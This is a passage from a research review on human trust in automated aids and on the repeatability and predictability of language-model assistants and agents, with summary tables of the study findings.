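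People also don't necessarily trust machines more to begin with. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, compared support from a person, an AI and a conventional decision aid in three experiments, on loans, X-ray images and industrial processes. Participants generally trusted the human support more than either machine. This is evidence against the idea that people generally believe machines are flawless. It doesn't rule out that trust in a machine starts lower and still falls further than trust in a person after the same error.

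Twenty young men with experience of driving farm vehicles relied less on the deer alarms than people without that experience. Sanchez offers a related explanation, that farmers may see any error as a sign of a permanent fault. But the men's trust ratings did not differ from those of the other young adults, so they may just have been in the habit of looking outside.

### Which claims about calibration hold?

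Calibrated trust may also improve performance less than designers hope. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Merritt and colleagues in which people whose trust more closely tracked changes in an aid's reliability did not perform significantly better or catch more of its failures. The table below lists this claim with the others that these experiments test.

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
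| People trust a reliable aid more than an unreliable one when they use both | Supported | Large differences in the aiming game and in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* |
| Trust rises as an aid improves | Mixed | Rittenberg and colleagues found a rise from a 70% start but a fall from a 50% start; Holland and colleagues found no change |
| Trust falls as an aid gets worse | Mixed | It fell for Rittenberg and colleagues but not for Holland and colleagues |
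| Feedback on every answer makes trust follow reliability | Unsupported | Trust stayed flat for Holland and Neyedli |
| Trust recovers after a brief, obvious failure | Supported | Full recovery within one drive for Ebinger and colleagues, though with only 20 drivers |
| People notice changes in reliability and adjust how much they follow advice | Mixed | Dependence followed reliability for Holland and colleagues, but could do so without anyone noticing a change |
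| People learn which kind of error an aid makes and check accordingly | Supported | Participants came to check different signals in Sanchez's experiment |
| Late errors reduce trust more than early ones | Mixed | True of final ratings for Sanchez, but not of ratings around each failure for Ebinger and colleagues |
| Any aid below 70% to 75% is worse than none | Unsupported | The break-even point depends on the user's own accuracy and the type of error; a 50% aid did not significantly reduce accuracy for Zhang and colleagues |
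| People expect machines to be perfect and punish their errors | Mixed | All-or-none beliefs predict larger losses of trust, but Rieger and colleagues found more trust in human support |
| People whose trust follows reliability more closely perform better | Unsupported | No significant link in the study by Merritt and colleagues |

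## Do the findings hold for language-model assistants and agents?

Most of the aids discussed so far gave narrow outputs, such as a crosshair position or a verdict on an object. A language model's output is open-ended, so its errors rarely fall in the same direction. A summary of a contract can omit a clause, invent one or misread a date, whereas a forecast of when something will happen can only be early or late. A few of a model's habits are consistent in direction, such as always writing too much, and a user can learn to correct for those.

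The same request can also produce different answers, which makes a language model less repeatable. Its errors can be harder to notice than a missile missing its target, because a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. Users who don't notice errors cannot learn in which cases they occur, even when the error boundary is sharp.

Finally, the provider may change the model while people are using it. The model's success rate may become less steady, and its errors may move to new cases, as they did after updates in the factory game. Even researchers can struggle to tell such a change from chance variation. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's result in a later run fell by more than the spread of its three earlier runs. The data could not show whether the provider had changed the model or whether the model's results vary more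 than three runs had revealed.

### Same score, different answers

The same paper shows how a single score can hide poor repeatability. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 engineering problems in each of three runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of them at least once, but only 16 every time. It solved the other eight in one or two of the three runs, so its overall accuracy was between 75% and 85%. On Rabanser and colleagues' formula for repeatability, Astra scores 1 and Sol about 0.72. However, Astra's record covers only 75 attempts, and a model that failed 4% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them.

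In *CatchBench* (2026), models read records of 126 agent runs and name a step in each. Two runs of Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.452 but named different steps in nine records. Two runs of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.476 and 0.500 and named different steps in six.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) has enough detail to show how such differences affect a user. GPT-5.4 twice sorted 1,131 records into those to keep for a literature review and those to reject. The two runs performed almost equally well overall but disagreed on 94 records (8.3%). The table shows how they sorted the 316 records that were actually eligible.

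| | Second run kept it | Second run rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| First run kept it | 247 | 14 |
| First run rejected it | 15 | 40 |

Each run missed about 55 eligible records, and 40 of these were the same across runs. If the misses had been random, the runs would have shared only about nine. Most of the errors were therefore repeatable, but a reviewer could not necessarily have recognised them beforehand.

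The unrepeatable errors were easier to find. The second run kept 55 records that the first had rejected, and 15 of them were eligible. A reviewer who checked 55 of the first run's rejections at random would have found only about five eligible records. Poor repeatability can therefore help a user who asks twice, because different answers warn of a possible error, while a perfectly repeatable model would give the same wrong answer both times.

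Some models already perform consistently on some tasks. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of extracting facts from technical datasheets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got all 25 items right in every repeat. A Qwen model's result stayed the same on only 13 items because of a fault in how the software ran the model. With its reasoning mode off, it got 25, 24 and 24 right in repeated runs. Inconsistent results may therefore come from the software rather than the model.

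*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that exam scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. The paper warns that a model with steady scores may still be systematically wrong on certain questions. A model can also earn the same score with different answers, as Claude Opus 5 did in *CatchBench*, so steady scores are weaker evidence of repeatability than they appear.

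### Open-ended answers

Repeatability is harder to measure when answers have no fixed form. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) had models pick out the main themes in customer feedback and measured "theme churn", which is zero if every run finds the same themes. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.616 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.706. Fable 5's churn rose from 0.552 with 100 records to 0.726 with 5,000. The paper compares these models with a specialised system, apparently its authors' own, that scored zero, so the measure may favour that system. Two analysts can also group the same comments differently without either being wrong.

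Similarity scores have the opposite weakness, because they may miss differences that matter. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) compared the meaning of answers to questions about H5N1 bird flu. GPT-5's answers had a similarity of 0.932 when the prompt was identical and 0.962 when it was reworded. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash were 0.968 and 0.966. These scores are high, but two long answers may score as similar even if one recommends a drug and the other warns against it.

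*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) avoids both problems by having models choose from a fixed list of actions in a crisis. When a model was given the same prompt five times, all five choices matched on 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 11% of prompts, the five choices included both no escalation and a nuclear option. These figures measure only consistency, so a model that chose the same reckless action every time would score well.

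### Rewording, confidence and task length

Rabanser and colleagues measured both accuracy and several kinds of consistency. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of agent tasks. GAIA contains 165 questions that require web browsing and other tools, and the version of τ-bench they used contains 26 simulated customer-service requests. Each agent attempted every task five times and received five rewordings of the instructions.

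Accuracy rose considerably over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability, as the paper broadly defines it, rose only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, even though the researchers switched off the models' deliberate randomness where they could. Smaller models were often at least as repeatable as larger ones. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on an earlier version of the paper with 14 models, gave repeatability scores of 30% to 75%. The researchers have since corrected a mistake in how that version stated the calculation, so this range may be out of date.

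Running each task only five times also makes agents look slightly more repeatable than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run should score 0, but uneven splits between successes and failures over five runs would raise its average score to 0.2.

To measure the effect of rewording, the researchers divided accuracy on the reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. Models differed widely on this measure, and several lost much more accuracy on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that an agent with few possible actions has fewer ways to go wrong when it misreads a request. The ratio can miss changes in which tasks an agent solves. An agent that solved 70 of 100 tasks with each wording would score 1, even if they were not the same 70.

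An agent could make up for erratic results by warning the user when it is likely to fail. The researchers asked each agent for its confidence after every task, and measured how often a success received higher confidence than a failure. Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but not reliably better at identifying their own failures. On τ-bench, most models' confidence did not distinguish successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With 26 tasks, this test could easily have missed a weak link between confidence and success.

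A model can succeed less often on longer tasks without being unpredictable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 its figures for Claude Mythos Preview were at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%, so the model succeeds less often as tasks get longer. A model that always completed the same half of the 16-hour tasks would have the same 50% figure as one with an even chance of completing each. If anything, the link with length helps users predict failure, because they can often judge beforehand whether a task is long.

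### How much of the error is scatter?

*The Hot Mess of AI* splits model errors into bias and variance by asking each question at least 30 times. On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to switch between answers. The paper then calculates

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means all of its error is scatter. The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which newer models have since overtaken.

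Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and with the number of actions they took. Harder questions need more reasoning, but difficulty did not fully explain the link with reasoning length. When the researchers split the answers to each question by length of reasoning, those with longer reasoning were more scattered, although about equally accurate. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones gave less scattered answers to easy questions but, if anything, more scattered answers to the hardest ones.

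Averaging several answers reduces the scatter. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Suppose bias accounts for 40 units of error and variance for 60. Averaging four answers reduces the variance to 15 and the total from 100 to 55. Players in the aiming game could not repeat a shot and average the results. Averaging is also impractical for an agent that sends emails or moves money.

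In the aiming game, a bias was useful because it was the same for every missile. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures bias separately for each question, so a model with a large bias on two questions could be wrong about them in unrelated ways. Someone who asks each question once gains nothing from knowing that the model would make the same mistake again. A low error-incoherence score therefore shows that a model's errors repeat when it is asked the same question, but not that users can learn to anticipate them.

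### Do people rely less on inconsistent answers?

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of the 34 cases where its first answer was right and in 9 of the 13 where that answer was wrong. Some became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself or changed its answer. One participant noticed that it gave two different years for Tesla's first car, kept asking, and reached the right answer.

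In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model whose answers the researchers had prepared. The researchers made half of the answers correct, and varied whether each came with an explanation and whether it came with sources. Participants never learned which answers were right. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

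People also agreed less with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But Kim and colleagues did not deliberately vary whether explanations contained contradictions. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain them, so people may have doubted those answers for other reasons, such as the questions themselves. The comparison also leaves out right answers, where a contradiction might make people reject good advice.

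*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) examined both the correctness and the consistency of a model's responses. Participants' answers agreed with the model's in 85% of cases when its response was consistent and 62% when it was not. The gap was larger for people who had watched a video that presented language models as machines. Inconsistency reduced reliance, but these percentages combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether it made reliance more appropriate.

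A contradiction helps users judge the current answer, like the reasoning that the adviser for uninhabited vehicles displayed. It would help them predict later errors only if they learned a pattern, for instance that the model tends to contradict itself about dates.

### Planning and acting with an agent

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent that writes a step-by-step plan and then carries it out. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and handled six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking flights and paying off a credit card. The study had four groups, which differed in whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could approve or correct each action.

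Three of the six initial plans were flawed. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions. The share who trusted each plan is derived from the study's calibrated trust scores.

| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
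| Changing alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Trust had very poor resolution, since it barely varied even though the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent.

However, their measure of calibration is questionable. They asked people whether carrying out the plan could produce a correct outcome, but scored the answers by the quality of the plan. Someone who trusted the credit card plan therefore counted as poorly calibrated, although the agent usually succeeded with it. Trusting the Japan plan counted as good calibration, although the agent nearly always chose an unsuitable itinerary.

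Involving people in the agent's planning and actions did not significantly change their trust ratings or improve calibration. It had no consistent effect on success, which averaged 54% with no involvement and 56% when people could change both the plan and the actions. Checking the agent's actions raised success on the Japan trip task from 6% to 23%. But people who edited sound plans tended to make them worse, and success on the alarm task fell. Involvement increased workload on the NASA-TLX. Editing plans affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while supervising actions affected effort and how well people felt they had done.

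Participants rated the agent's predictability, but the study did not vary it. The average rating was 3.30 out of 5, on a scale that combines understanding with predictability. The agent's results varied anyway. In the fully automatic group, where participants could not intervene, the repair booking succeeded for 44% and failed for the rest. Each participant saw only one attempt, so they could not tell how inconsistent the agent was.

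Splitting a decision into steps may help people catch an AI's errors without making those errors easier to predict. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) had 233 people check claims with an AI's help. One claim, about a trade treaty, contained three facts to verify. Some participants worked through the same steps as the AI, with the documents it had used for each, while others made a single decision.

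The stepwise method did not improve accuracy or reliance overall. It helped when the AI's advice was misleading, but it also made people less confident and less willing to follow the AI. The researchers then asked some participants to judge how useful each document was, hoping to make them check more carefully. These participants did worse, perhaps because of the extra mental effort. The study did not examine predictability.

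### What can we infer from older aids?

As of 2026, no experiment seems to have varied a language model's accuracy and predictability independently. Claims about their separate effects on trust, reliance or workload are therefore inferences from simpler aids, some of which are safer than others.

Reliability will probably raise trust in a language model when users see how its work turns out, as it did in the aiming game. When users see only a plausible answer or plan, trust may be high whether or not the model succeeds, as it was with the planning agent.

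The advantage of the reliable but biased aiming agent should carry over to errors that users can see and correct. If an assistant always estimates that programming jobs will take half as long as they do, a manager can learn to double its estimates. There is less reason to expect this benefit for factual mistakes, because a user who foresees one may still not know the right answer.

Predictable errors may also reduce workload less than they did in the aiming game, where players could leave most of the reliable biased agent's aims alone. Much of the work of supervising a language-model agent is reading its output, and predictable errors would reduce this work only if users knew which parts they could safely skip.
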